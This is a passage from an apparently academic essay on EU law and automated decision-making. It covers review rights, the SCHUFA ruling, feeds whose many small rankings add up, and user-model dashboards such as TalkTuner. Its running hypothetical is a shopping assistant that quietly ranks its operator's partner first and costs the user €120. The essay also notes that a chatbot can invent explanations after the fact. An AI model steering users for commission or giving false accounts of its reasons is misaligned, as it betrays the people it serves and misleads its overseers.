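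A duty of loyalty suits this case much better than product liability. Courts have traditionally made a disloyal fiduciary give up its profit even if the client lost nothing. Under that remedy, Joel wouldn't have to prove what he would otherwise have bought, and the operator would lose its reason for steering him. Product liability is a poor fit because the assistant cost him money but didn't make him ill. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will have to pay for injuries to people without proof of fault, but not for lost money.

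The result changes if Joel told the assistant that he reacts badly to a certain lens material, and the partner's lenses contain it. If the lenses inflame his eyes, he has a physical injury and could argue that an assistant that stores health details and ignores them is defective. The operator might answer that a recommendation is only information, or that Joel was careless in approving the order. A court could order the operator to disclose how the assistant had ranked the lenses, and could presume a defect if the operator refused.

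Existing consumer law may offer Joel more help with the €120 than either proposal currently does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans search results that hide paid placement, and it gives consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to remedies such as compensation. A list the assistant produces at Joel's request could plausibly count as search results, but it is harder to argue that an unprompted suggestion does.

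None of this helps Joel unless he suspects something. He has seen only his own shortlists, and each one contained sensible lenses. A consumer organisation that collected thousands of users' lists could check how often the partner came first when someone else sold the same quality for less.

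## The case against a general right to human review

Someone can think that benefits offices use terrible software and still oppose a general right to human review, because they would rather fix the software than pay someone to check its results one at a time. The American law professor Aziz Huq takes roughly this position. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four kinds of justification for such a right, rejects them all, and tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

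### Huq's argument

People have a part in every automated decision, because engineers choose the training data, decide what the software should predict and keep adjusting it. Huq concludes that a right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have somebody look at a person's case after the software has classified them. Supporters of the right have to show that this later review adds something.

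He limits his argument to decisions that government officials make in large numbers, where there is enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict. That includes bail and many welfare decisions, but not complex trials or decisions that depend on a moral judgement or on cause and effect. In a study of hip replacements, for example, software could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit, but not how much the operation would help each of them.

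Some of these limits have eased since 2020. A language model can now read a claimant's letter and respond to a reason no programmer anticipated. Pointing to what machines can't do no longer settles whether officials should let a model make moral judgements.

Huq thinks the evidence on accuracy mostly favours software. He also argues that human review can harm dignity rather than protect it, because a claimant who has to explain her life to a stranger and is then summed up in a few minutes may find this more humiliating than an impersonal result. This seems right about rushed hearings, but it supports letting people choose whether to face a reviewer, which a right to review on request already does.

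Some people object that software judges a person by what others like her have done. Huq replies that governments do this all the time, as when they require everyone to wear a seat belt. He sees more of a problem with it when officials are blaming someone for a past act. If a court held a man liable because most people like him were guilty, he would have less reason to behave well, since good behaviour wouldn't protect him. So the case for leaving decisions to software is weaker where it accuses people, as Uber's did when it suspended drivers for suspected fraud.

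Supporters also hope that human review will restrain powerful organisations. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can use such a right to change who holds power, and Solove has similar doubts about privacy rights.

Instead of a general right to human review, Huq proposes standards for the software. Its risk scores should be calibrated, which in statistics means that predictions come true at the stated rate, so that about 20% of the people with a predicted 20% chance of default do default. The software should also avoid relying on flawed data, perform as well as the industry's common standards require, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves most of the details to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates the idea more broadly, as a right to better decisions whether people or machines make them.

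Either version would be hard for one person to enforce, since she sees only her own result. In practice she would depend on a regulator or auditor, so Huq's individual right would probably work much like public oversight.

### What happens when people appeal

The hardest case for Huq to answer is one he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was about to lose her chance of federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have access to such an official.

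Huq answers that a right to review wouldn't go only to Catherine Taylors. People whom the software refused correctly would appeal too, and he calls them Elizabeth Taylors. Reviewers can't always tell the two groups apart, and wealth, education and persistence may predict who appeals better than the merits do. Invented numbers show how review could then increase the total number of errors:

| | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused |
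|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the software | 500 | 9,500 |
| People who appeal | 300 | 1,700 |
| Refusals the reviewer reverses | 240 | 255 |

The reviewer in this example is fairly good. She corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals that reach her and reverses only 15% of the correct ones. But most of the people who appeal were correctly refused, so she makes 255 new errors while fixing 240, and the total rises from 500 to 515. Real reviewers may do worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the software when they overrode it.

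However, this calculation gives all errors equal weight. If wrongly refusing someone housing does twice as much harm as wrongly granting it, the reviewer has prevented 480 units of harm and caused 255. Huq rightly points out that reversing a correct refusal does harm, because the housing could have gone to someone who needed it more. But review can add errors and still do more good than harm.

He also argues that a hearing is often pointless because the law already lists which facts count. If only income matters, a claimant gains nothing by explaining her other circumstances. That doesn't answer Taylor, though, because even the strictest rule gives the wrong result if the official applies it to somebody else's record.

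### Formulas against experts

The claim that software is more accurate has a long history, most of it from before machine learning. Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in her head, from mechanical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the evidence the same way every time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing the two on questions of human health and behaviour.

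On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies the two did about equally well, which still favours the formula if it costs less. The mechanical predictions kept their advantage when the experts were more experienced. The experts also did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is a reason to doubt that a face-to-face hearing would improve predictions.

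The best-known comparison with machine learning concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, examined about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The researchers trained software to predict who would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, basing release decisions on these predictions could have reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

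Such a comparison is incomplete because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have turned up in court. One of the researchers' tests relied on some judges being stricter than others, although they handle similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the software pick ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the software's 80 miss court, the software chose better than the strict judge did.

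The headline figures also depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and no court used the software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for policymakers, points out that the researchers did not address whether judges should set bail or how much. Huq himself calls the example ambiguous, because better predictions might not lead prosecutors and judges to jail people less often or more wisely.

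Judges may also have known things that weren't in the data, or cared about more than missed appearances. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later developed a method to separate such reasons from mistakes. He estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate is compatible with most judges making no such mistakes.

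A more recent comparison favours the judge. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate.

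The two bail studies tested different software. Kleinberg's team trained theirs on the city's records, while the Wisconsin score adds up points for a few facts such as age and past convictions. The language model is well behind today's. So the older research gives a reason to expect that good software will often beat an expert, but it doesn't show whether the product a court has just bought will.

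### Cost, choice and secrecy

Human review would cost money even if reviewers never made mistakes. The number of posts a large platform ranks rules out routine review, but not review on request. A platform with 45 million users, the size at which the EU's strictest rules begin, would make 9 billion placements a day if each user saw 200 posts. Checking each placement for one second would take more than 300,000 full-time reviewers. If users contested one placement in a million and each review took five minutes, 94 reviewers would be enough.

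European business groups have mostly based their arguments on cost and legal certainty. *Ensuring Effective Burden Reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by BusinessEurope, a confederation of national business federations, calls it vital to consider what complying with the GDPR costs companies, and discusses small firms and a risk-based approach. The Danish federation, Dansk Industri (2026), and its Finnish and Swedish counterparts asked legislators to clarify how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, particularly in deciding which systems are high-risk. In June the Swedish federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council's draft would bring uncertainty, stricter application and more reliance on non-binding guidance.

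In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, written for the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets that the Council's May draft put the looser test for contracts only in the preamble. He also objects that the draft lets the data protection authorities write the criteria for automated decisions, since he blames their strict readings for much of the problem.

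A company can accept all of this without believing that software is more accurate than people. The complaint about uncertainty seems the stronger objection, because a lender can budget for a clear duty to review refusals but not for one whose meaning changes with the next guideline. But that is a reason to define human review precisely rather than abolish it.

Sceptics also point out that people choose personalised services. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and these users spent much less time on the platforms. If people enjoy personalised ranking, a rule that makes it expensive takes away something they want.

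The last practical worry is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Huq gives the worry about trade secrets little weight, since companies also use contracts to stop their employees from passing on what they know. Both worries apply more to explanations than to reviews. A lender may not want to tell a possible fraudster that it refused an application because three others came from the same phone. But its own reviewer could find out that the applicant shares the phone with her sisters, and approve the loan without revealing the rule.

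### Unusual people and disputed goals

Accuracy on average doesn't help someone whose case is unusual. If 10% of borrowers default, a score that gives every applicant a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but uses no information about any of them. In a famous example from Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began the modern debate over clinical prediction in the 1950s, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the formula's prediction.

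Meehl also warned that experts find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula, which is much the same worry Huq has about reviewers. A sensible way to decide when to allow an exception is to ask how easily someone can check the new fact. A reviewer can read one letter and confirm that a bank froze the wrong account. But if the question is whether an applicant is more reliable than her record suggests, the reviewer can't confirm it, and the formula will probably do better than the reviewer's impression.

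A different weakness of the argument from choice is that people may use a service mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students about giving up TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted $59 on average to leave while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. It would be a mistake to treat their use of TikTok as approval of the app, let alone of one setting in its feed.

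More fundamentally, accuracy matters only if the software predicts the right thing. Bail has a legal purpose that a missed court appearance plainly defeats, but the operator of Ruth's feed chose its own goal. Even if the software predicted perfectly what she would share, the quarrel would still rise to the top once the engineers gave shares more weight. Huq would abandon software that evaluates teachers if nothing measurable corresponds to good teaching. By the same standard, his argument doesn't apply well to a feed that can count clicks but can't measure whether Ruth's evening was well spent.

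Human review wouldn't solve this problem either, because a reviewer who applied the operator's weights would put the quarrel first too. Solving it would require changing the goal, either through a regulator or through a law that makes the operator loyal to its users.

### Where both sides agree

Supporters of review rarely want a person to check every ranking, and most sceptics agree that software should be tested. Citron wanted agencies to test their systems as well as hold hearings. Huq accepts audits and acknowledges that individual reviews might help uncover faults that affect many people.

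They agree less about contested, high-stakes decisions. Huq would keep people in charge of complex trials and moral judgements, but he opposes even a narrow right to appeal a bad result from a prediction. Few governments go that far. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, although often only in ethics guidelines. A risk-based approach of the kind BusinessEurope discusses would also put the strongest safeguards where mistakes do the most damage.

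The case for review is strongest when a decision matters a great deal and the person contests it with a checkable fact that the software didn't have. Catherine Taylor's case met all these conditions. She stood to lose her housing assistance, and an official could find the error by comparing her with the record.

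## Whether continuous influence contains a decision to review

A feed rarely produces an outcome that someone could check in the way an official did for Catherine Taylor. In Europe, a right to human review depends on a decision with a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Persistent behavioural models influence people mostly through small acts, each of which would fall far below this threshold. Anyone who wants to extend review rights to feeds and assistants has to show that a long series of trivial acts can amount to a decision, or find something other than a decision to review.

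### Why a score counted as a decision

The most important ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

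The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, in this case the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that software had produced this result. To decide whether it had a significant effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and refused the loan in almost all cases when it was too low. Because the score largely determined whether someone got a loan, the Court held that calculating it was already a decision.

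The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank had made a decision, only the bank would have owed the woman an explanation of the logic, and banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If banks treated the same score as a minor consideration among many, it would presumably not be a decision. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court reasoned similarly about software that scored jobseekers' prospects, where much depended on how far advisers relied on the score in practice.

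SCHUFA therefore lets a person trace a serious outcome back to the calculation behind it, but it helps much less when the person can't point to such an outcome. The Court's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria strengthened the right to an explanation but didn't test this limit, because the phone company had plainly refused the customer a contract.

### How far the ruling reaches

The EU's data protection authorities treat an effect as significant if the decision could have a prolonged or permanent impact on someone, exclude or discriminate against them, or significantly affect their circumstances, behaviour or choices. Their clearest examples are decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places.

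Most advertising falls short of the threshold. The authorities give the example of an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop aimed at women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35. But they also describe someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes up the offers and gets deeper into debt. A single loan advertisement would hardly do this, so the word "regularly" implies that repetition counts.

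EDPB (2025), a draft on online platforms by the board of these authorities, lists what can make an advertisement significant. The factors include how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advertisement reaches her, and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of her vulnerabilities. The board would consider these factors even for one advertisement shown to one person, but it doesn't limit the assessment to single deliveries.

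The same draft suggests that showing someone particular content in a feed could be a decision if it has serious economic or social effects, and singles out recommendations of jobs and housing. That seems right, because if a platform never shows a woman the flats she could afford, she loses much the same thing as an applicant whom a landlord rejects.

Companies were unhappy with this. EDPB (2026) counts 33 responses to the draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations, whose comments focused on Article 22 and a few other topics. Meta objected that the board was stretching the article to cover routine operations that platforms need to keep users safe and that have no legal or similarly significant effect. Ecommerce Europe, which represents online shops, shared the board's concern about significant effects but asked it to clarify how far the article applies to recommender systems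 that have no such effects.

The board kept its position in the final version, EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September 2026. But it says only that it "cannot be excluded" that a recommendation is a decision, notably where the consequences can be serious, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. A jobseeker could cite them, but they don't help Ruth much with her quarrels.

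A personalised price looks like a decision, since software calculates one figure for one person, but its effect is usually small. The authorities' example of a significant effect is a price so high that it effectively bars someone from buying. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, is more concerned with the total, and warns that some groups could consistently pay more. Someone who pays 2% extra on €6,000 of online shopping a year loses €120, even if no single price stops her from buying.

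The person who relies on an assistant's output is usually the user herself. If she picks the first item on the shortlist 95 times out of 100, she draws on the ranking about as strongly as the German banks drew on the score. But the Court was concerned with a bank that could refuse somebody else a loan. A court would have to go further to hold that software decides for a person because she tends to follow its advice.

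A Dutch ruling about workers comes closer to recognising that small effects add up. In April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal included the assignment of rides and the calculation of fares among the automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. One ride is worth only a few euros, so the finding makes most sense if the effect is judged by drivers' income over time. It may not apply to a feed, because courts can add up wages much more easily than they can add up what someone has read.

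### A hundred thousand rankings

Suppose Ruth's feed makes 100,000 rankings a year, each of which determines whether she sees one post. Her council offers €3,000 grants for insulating old houses, and 40 posts about the grants could appear in her feed before the deadline. Hardly anyone shares posts about insulation, so the higher weight on shares pushes them down. Each post's chance of reaching her falls from 10% under the old weight to 2% under the new one.

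If these chances are independent, the probability that she sees none of the 40 posts is:

old weight: 0.90⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

new weight: 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The risk that she never sees a post about the grant in her feed has risen from 1.5% to 45%, although no single ranking changed her chance of seeing a post by more than eight percentage points. A right to have one ranking reviewed would be nearly useless to her, because if a reviewer restored the old chance for one post, the risk would still be about 41%.

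Ruth didn't apply for the grant, so nobody has refused her. If the council's software had refused her, she would have had a good case under Article 22.

Purchases add up more simply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the year's rankings show her a gardening product in place of something else, and that each raises the chance of a €30 purchase by 0.2 percentage points. Each ranking then increases her spending by six cents on average, and together they increase it by €300.

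Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, described this kind of influence in *'Hypernudge'* (2017). A nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes how options appear without banning any of them or changing their cost much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges all its customers in the same way. A hypernudge is tailored to each person and keeps changing. The software adjusts what someone sees each time she reacts, and also in response to how the whole population behaves. The operator stores her reactions and can reuse them for other purposes.

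Yeung distinguishes systems that decide automatically from systems that guide a person's own decisions. Ruth chooses everything she reads and buys, but only from what the software has shown her. Article 22 fits this second kind of system badly, because a lawyer who searches Ruth's year for a decision by the software will find 100,000 rankings and many decisions that Ruth made herself.

The concept of a hypernudge explains how such influence works, but not how strong it is or whether it does harm. A map app that keeps rerouting a driver around traffic does everything Yeung describes, and most drivers are glad of it. So someone who wants a right to review has to show both that the system is a hypernudge and that it changed something important, such as whether Ruth heard about €3,000.

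### Four things a reviewer could examine

A right to review could cover a single output, the person's profile, the rule or objective the system follows, or everything the system did over a period.

| Unit of review | What the reviewer looks at | Possible remedy | What the review would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | A refusal, price or recommendation, and the data behind it | Reverse or replace it | Effects that build up over many outputs |
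| The profile | The data and inferences about one person | Correct, delete or restrict them | Harm from an accurate profile, and the operator's settings |
| The rule or objective | Weights, goals and tests of their effects | Change the setting for everyone | Effects on unusual people, and losses they have already suffered |
| A period of conduct | What the system showed or did over some weeks, and what it would have done under other settings | Stop the pattern, restore a lost chance or pay compensation | Urgent single acts, and anything the log leaves out |

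Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, specify when a single output should be overturned. They identify three kinds of evidence that should change a decision-maker's mind by its own standards: evidence that the system used wrong facts about the person, evidence that equally good models disagree about her, and further evidence that would overturn the result. They also argue that telling someone which changes would have led to a different result isn't enough, because it shows at most that the model makes mistakes about people like her, not that it made one in her case.

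This account works well for a loan, because the lender can be wrong about whether the applicant would repay. It doesn't work for the insulation posts, because the feed predicted that Ruth was unlikely to share them and was probably right. A reviewer applying the operator's own standards would therefore find nothing to overturn.

A review of her profile would fail for a similar reason, since the profile is accurate. A regulator can also examine how a company makes its profiles. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies that run the largest platforms to submit an audited description of their profiling techniques, and Amazon (2026) has published a non-confidential version of its own. The description covers a company's customers in general, so examining it is closer to reviewing the rule than to reviewing anyone's profile.

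A review of the rule would find that the share weight caused Ruth's problem by ranking useful posts low when nobody wants to share them. The operator could then exempt public notices from the weighting for all users, though too late for Ruth's grant. But the reviewer would probably work with averages, which can look fine while a few people miss something that matters a great deal to them.

Only a review of the whole period would discover her loss. The reviewer would take the weeks before the deadline, list the 40 candidate posts, and run the feed again with the old weight to see how many would have reached her. This requires a record of the posts Ruth did not see, which an operator has little reason to keep. Privacy rules may also discourage such records. In its draft, the EDPB wanted platforms not to keep a history of which feed options a user had chosen. That protects users, but a reviewer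 might be unable to tell which version of the feed Ruth was using in March.

Using Article 22 to review periods faces a serious objection. The article is a prohibition with exceptions, so a company has to know in advance whether what it plans to do is a decision. Nobody can say which of the 100,000 rankings would have turned Ruth's feed into a decision.

Other areas of law judge conduct over time. English harassment law requires a course of conduct on at least two occasions, and EU law limits average weekly working hours over a period of months. But a feed's effect on what someone knows is harder to measure than working hours. A workable rule for feeds would probably need something countable, such as a group's share of job advertisements or the extra amount the group pays over a year.

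It seems best to look for harm by reviewing a system's effects over a period of time, and to fix it by changing the system's rules. Reviewers would still examine single outputs for refusals, suspensions and other acts that are serious in themselves, where this kind of review already works reasonably well.

### Reviewing an assistant from its log

An assistant is easier to review than a feed because it performs fewer acts and many of them leave a trace, but the unit of review still matters. Joel's assistant cost him €120 by favouring a partner's contact lenses for eight months. A reviewer who looked at a single order or at his profile would find nothing wrong, because each order was for a sensible pair of lenses that he had approved and his profile contained the right prescription. The reviewer would see the preference for the partner in the ranking rule if the operator disclosed it. Without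 that disclosure, the reviewer would still find it in the eight months of shortlists, if they included the lenses Joel never saw.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. There is also an entry for each time one agent hands work to another. For Joel's lenses, the log would need to record:

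- the standing permission the assistant relied on, and when he gave it
- the remembered facts and inferences it used
- every option it compared, with the price at the time, including those it left off the shortlist
- the ranking settings in force and any commission the operator would earn
- what Joel saw and what he approved
- what the assistant then did, and what happened as a result.

A list of completed actions would show Joel eight orders but no cheaper lenses. An explanation written by the assistant afterwards would not be enough either, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. The software should record searches, prices and settings as it uses them.

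The log helps only after the event, so the assistant also needs a rule for when to stop and ask. A simple one is to ask if

(chance that the user would object) × (harm that nobody could undo) > (cost of interrupting the user)

If there is a 2% chance that Joel would object to a non-refundable €400 flight, the expected loss is €8, so asking him is worth half a minute of his time. At the same odds, the expected loss on a €5 bag of coffee is €0.10, and he would probably prefer not to be asked.

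However, this rule has the same weakness as Article 22 if the assistant applies it to each act separately. It could make 300 purchases of €5 and spend €1,500 in a year without asking once. The assistant therefore needs to keep a running total too, and could stop once it has spent €100 since Joel last checked. It should also ask whenever the operator earns money from one of the options, because an operator has a reason to underestimate the chance that Joel would object.

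How often a user should check the assistant's log depends on how long its actions can be undone. The user can delete a calendar entry or restore an archived email at almost any time. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so reading the log once a week leaves at least a week to return anything unwanted. A user who reads it once a month will miss the deadline for many purchases.

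The assistant should ask before doing anything that can't be undone, such as declining a job interview or telling a stranger about an illness, even if it costs nothing. The hardest case is an option that the assistant never mentioned, because Joel has nothing to reverse and won't know that he missed anything unless the log includes rejected options.

### What would settle the question

A ruling by the Court of Justice that cumulative effects count would settle most of the legal dispute. Both sides could quote SCHUFA, where the court wrote that the concept of a decision can include "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways". Ruth's lawyer could argue that 40 rankings are a number of acts. The more natural reading is that acts of many different kinds can each be a decision, which wouldn't help Ruth.

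She would do better to rely on the Court's reasoning about gaps in protection. The Court refused to let companies escape Article 22 by splitting the work between a credit agency and a bank. A company that splits one large effect into thousands of tiny ones also escapes the article. The operator would answer that the article gives people a right to contest "the decision", which assumes that someone can identify it. It could add that feeds are already subject to the Digital Services Act, so the gap is smaller than the one in SCHUFA.

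Ruth's argument from the law's purpose seems stronger than the operator's argument from its wording when a feed recommends jobs or homes, but weaker when the feed entertains people. A court could accept an argument based on cumulative effects for job and housing recommendations without treating every feed as a series of regulated decisions.

Even then, much would depend on who has to prove that the total effect was significant. Privacy International (2017) argued that this burden should not fall on the person affected, particularly in targeted advertising. If it does, a favourable ruling would help very few people, because someone like Ruth would have to reconstruct 40 rankings from data that only the operator has. Legislators could settle both points sooner than a court, since they are already rewriting Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus. They could add that repeated acts count together,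 and that an operator that keeps no record of them has to prove their effect was small.

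## Whether seeing the model gives people control

Ruth wouldn't need a court to reconstruct 40 rankings if she could see what her feed had learned about her and change it before the grant deadline. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly in small studies, many of which measured how people felt about a system instead of what the system did afterwards.

Legibility can fail to give people control in three ways. The display may not match what drives the output, the control may not change the ranking, or nobody may have time to use the control.

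### TalkTuner

The best-known attempt to show people an implicit profile is TalkTuner, a dashboard that Yida Chen and colleagues built in 2024. It appears beside a chatbot and shows how the chatbot seems to classify the user by age, gender, education and wealth. The chatbot was Llama-2-Chat-13B, which Meta had released openly, so the researchers could read its internal numbers.

They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play users with a given age, gender, education or wealth, and collected a few thousand conversations for each attribute. They then trained linear probes on them. A linear probe multiplies each of the chatbot's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

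Suppose the chatbot had only two internal numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights for "has a degree" were 0.9 and 0.4. The total would be 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which the standard formula converts into a probability of 80%. If the user says she has no degree, the software can subtract three times the weights from the internal numbers, changing them to −0.7 and −2.2. The total falls to −1.51 and the probability to 18%, and the chatbot writes its answer from the altered numbers.

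TalkTuner used one set of probes for the display and another for steering. The display probes were better at guessing the attribute, and the steering probes were better at changing the answers. So the bar a user saw and the button next to it relied on slightly different readings.

Nineteen people tried three versions: an ordinary chatbot, one that displayed the readings, and one that also let them change the readings. They asked for help with everyday tasks such as choosing an outfit for a party or planning a trip. Most liked seeing the readings, though some found them unsettling. People who changed a reading could see how the advice changed, and some discovered stereotypes this way. They also reported a greater sense of control. But the evidence is mostly what people said about the experience, so it doesn't show that they got better trips or outfits.

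### When the display is wrong

TalkTuner's display probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the invented users. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations to test how much of that accuracy was possible without looking inside the chatbot.

| Attribute | TalkTuner's display probe | Classifier that saw only the wording |
|---|---|---|
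| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Wealth | 97% | 96% |

The probes may therefore have picked up clues in the text that the chatbot itself never used. The classifier had also partly learned GPT-3.5's style, so its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama.

Garg points out that this doesn't rule out chatbots having a model of their users. In 2025, the TalkTuner group (Chen, Wu and colleagues) reported more direct evidence. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, they found similar internal patterns in several open chatbots. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular internal quantity, and concluded that the patterns helped determine the chatbots' answers.

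Tests on real people give a better idea of how often such readings are wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. They applied it to people's conversations with chatbots and compared its readings of each user's gender with the gender the user had stated in a survey, and with the gender the chatbot assumed when asked to write an obituary or short biographical summary of the user.

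The decoder matched people's stated gender 61% of the time, slightly better than the 56% the researchers got by asking the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's own assumption 73% of the time. The second figure matters more for a dashboard. If a chatbot mistakes a woman for a man, the display should show "man" so that she can see the mistake and correct it. But in about a quarter of these conversations, the display would have shown users something different from what the chatbot went on to assume.

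These figures cover only gender, in one fairly small model. Choi and colleagues couldn't find suitable test questions for other attributes or for a larger model, partly because the questions themselves influenced the answers. When they asked the chatbot to write a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always female.

They also found that a decoder using one middle layer of the network often read an attribute adequately, but they could change the chatbot's behaviour reliably only with a decoder that used all the layers. A display could therefore be accurate while the button beside it had little effect.

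A user may not be able to correct a chatbot's picture of her by telling it the truth about herself. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tracked chatbots' internal picture of a user from her introduction through six more rounds of conversation. For some groups, stereotyped clues still affected that picture after the user had stated who she was. Steering the chatbots' internal numbers towards her stated identity reduced this effect.

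Newer methods may produce readings that are easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes one that first translates a model's internal numbers into a small set of concepts with readable descriptions, such as "violence", and then answers questions from those concepts. An auditor can at least see which concepts led to an answer.

The explanations a feed gives for its choices can be false. TikTok lets users ask why it showed them a video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), Sepehr Mousavi, Krishna Gummadi and Savvas Zannettou tested these explanations with automated accounts whose entire history they knew. Some explanations cited things the accounts had never done, such as commenting on similar videos. A user who believed such an explanation might try to change her feed by not commenting on similar videos, which would have no effect.

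### Trust without better results

Even a good display may not change what people do. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a chart, based on the chatbot's internal readings, that predicted how empathetic, honest or sycophantic it would be. The others saw only definitions of these traits. The chart described the chatbot, not its user, but the experiment is one of the few randomised tests of showing ordinary people a model's internal readings.

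People needed the help, since they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They tended to expect more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the readings showed. Yet people who saw the chart wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't (1.64 against 1.58 on average) and ended up with similar chatbots. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

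They still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7. At the end, they also trusted their chatbots more than the other group did, averaging 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because they had already reported slightly more trust before they saw it, and their trust didn't rise significantly more than the other group's. If the chart did increase trust, that would not be entirely good, because its least reliable reading was for the tendency to make things up.

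An explanation can also confuse people. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people look for laptops using a chatbot that could explain its ranking on request. Several participants liked this feature in principle, but the explanation caused the most severe usability problem in the study. Some participants wanted controls they could operate directly instead of asking for changes in the chat.

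In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with information about an AI system. Their answers included changes of belief as well as practical steps. When asked about learning which variables the system had used, one doctor could think only of trusting it more. That may be reasonable for a doctor who can overrule the software. But for someone the software describes, gaining trust without gaining influence could be worse than learning nothing about the system.

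In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had settings, even if the settings didn't work. Asking people whether they feel in control therefore doesn't show whether the controls work.

### When the control does not reach the ranking

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or no signal if the volunteer was in the control group. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

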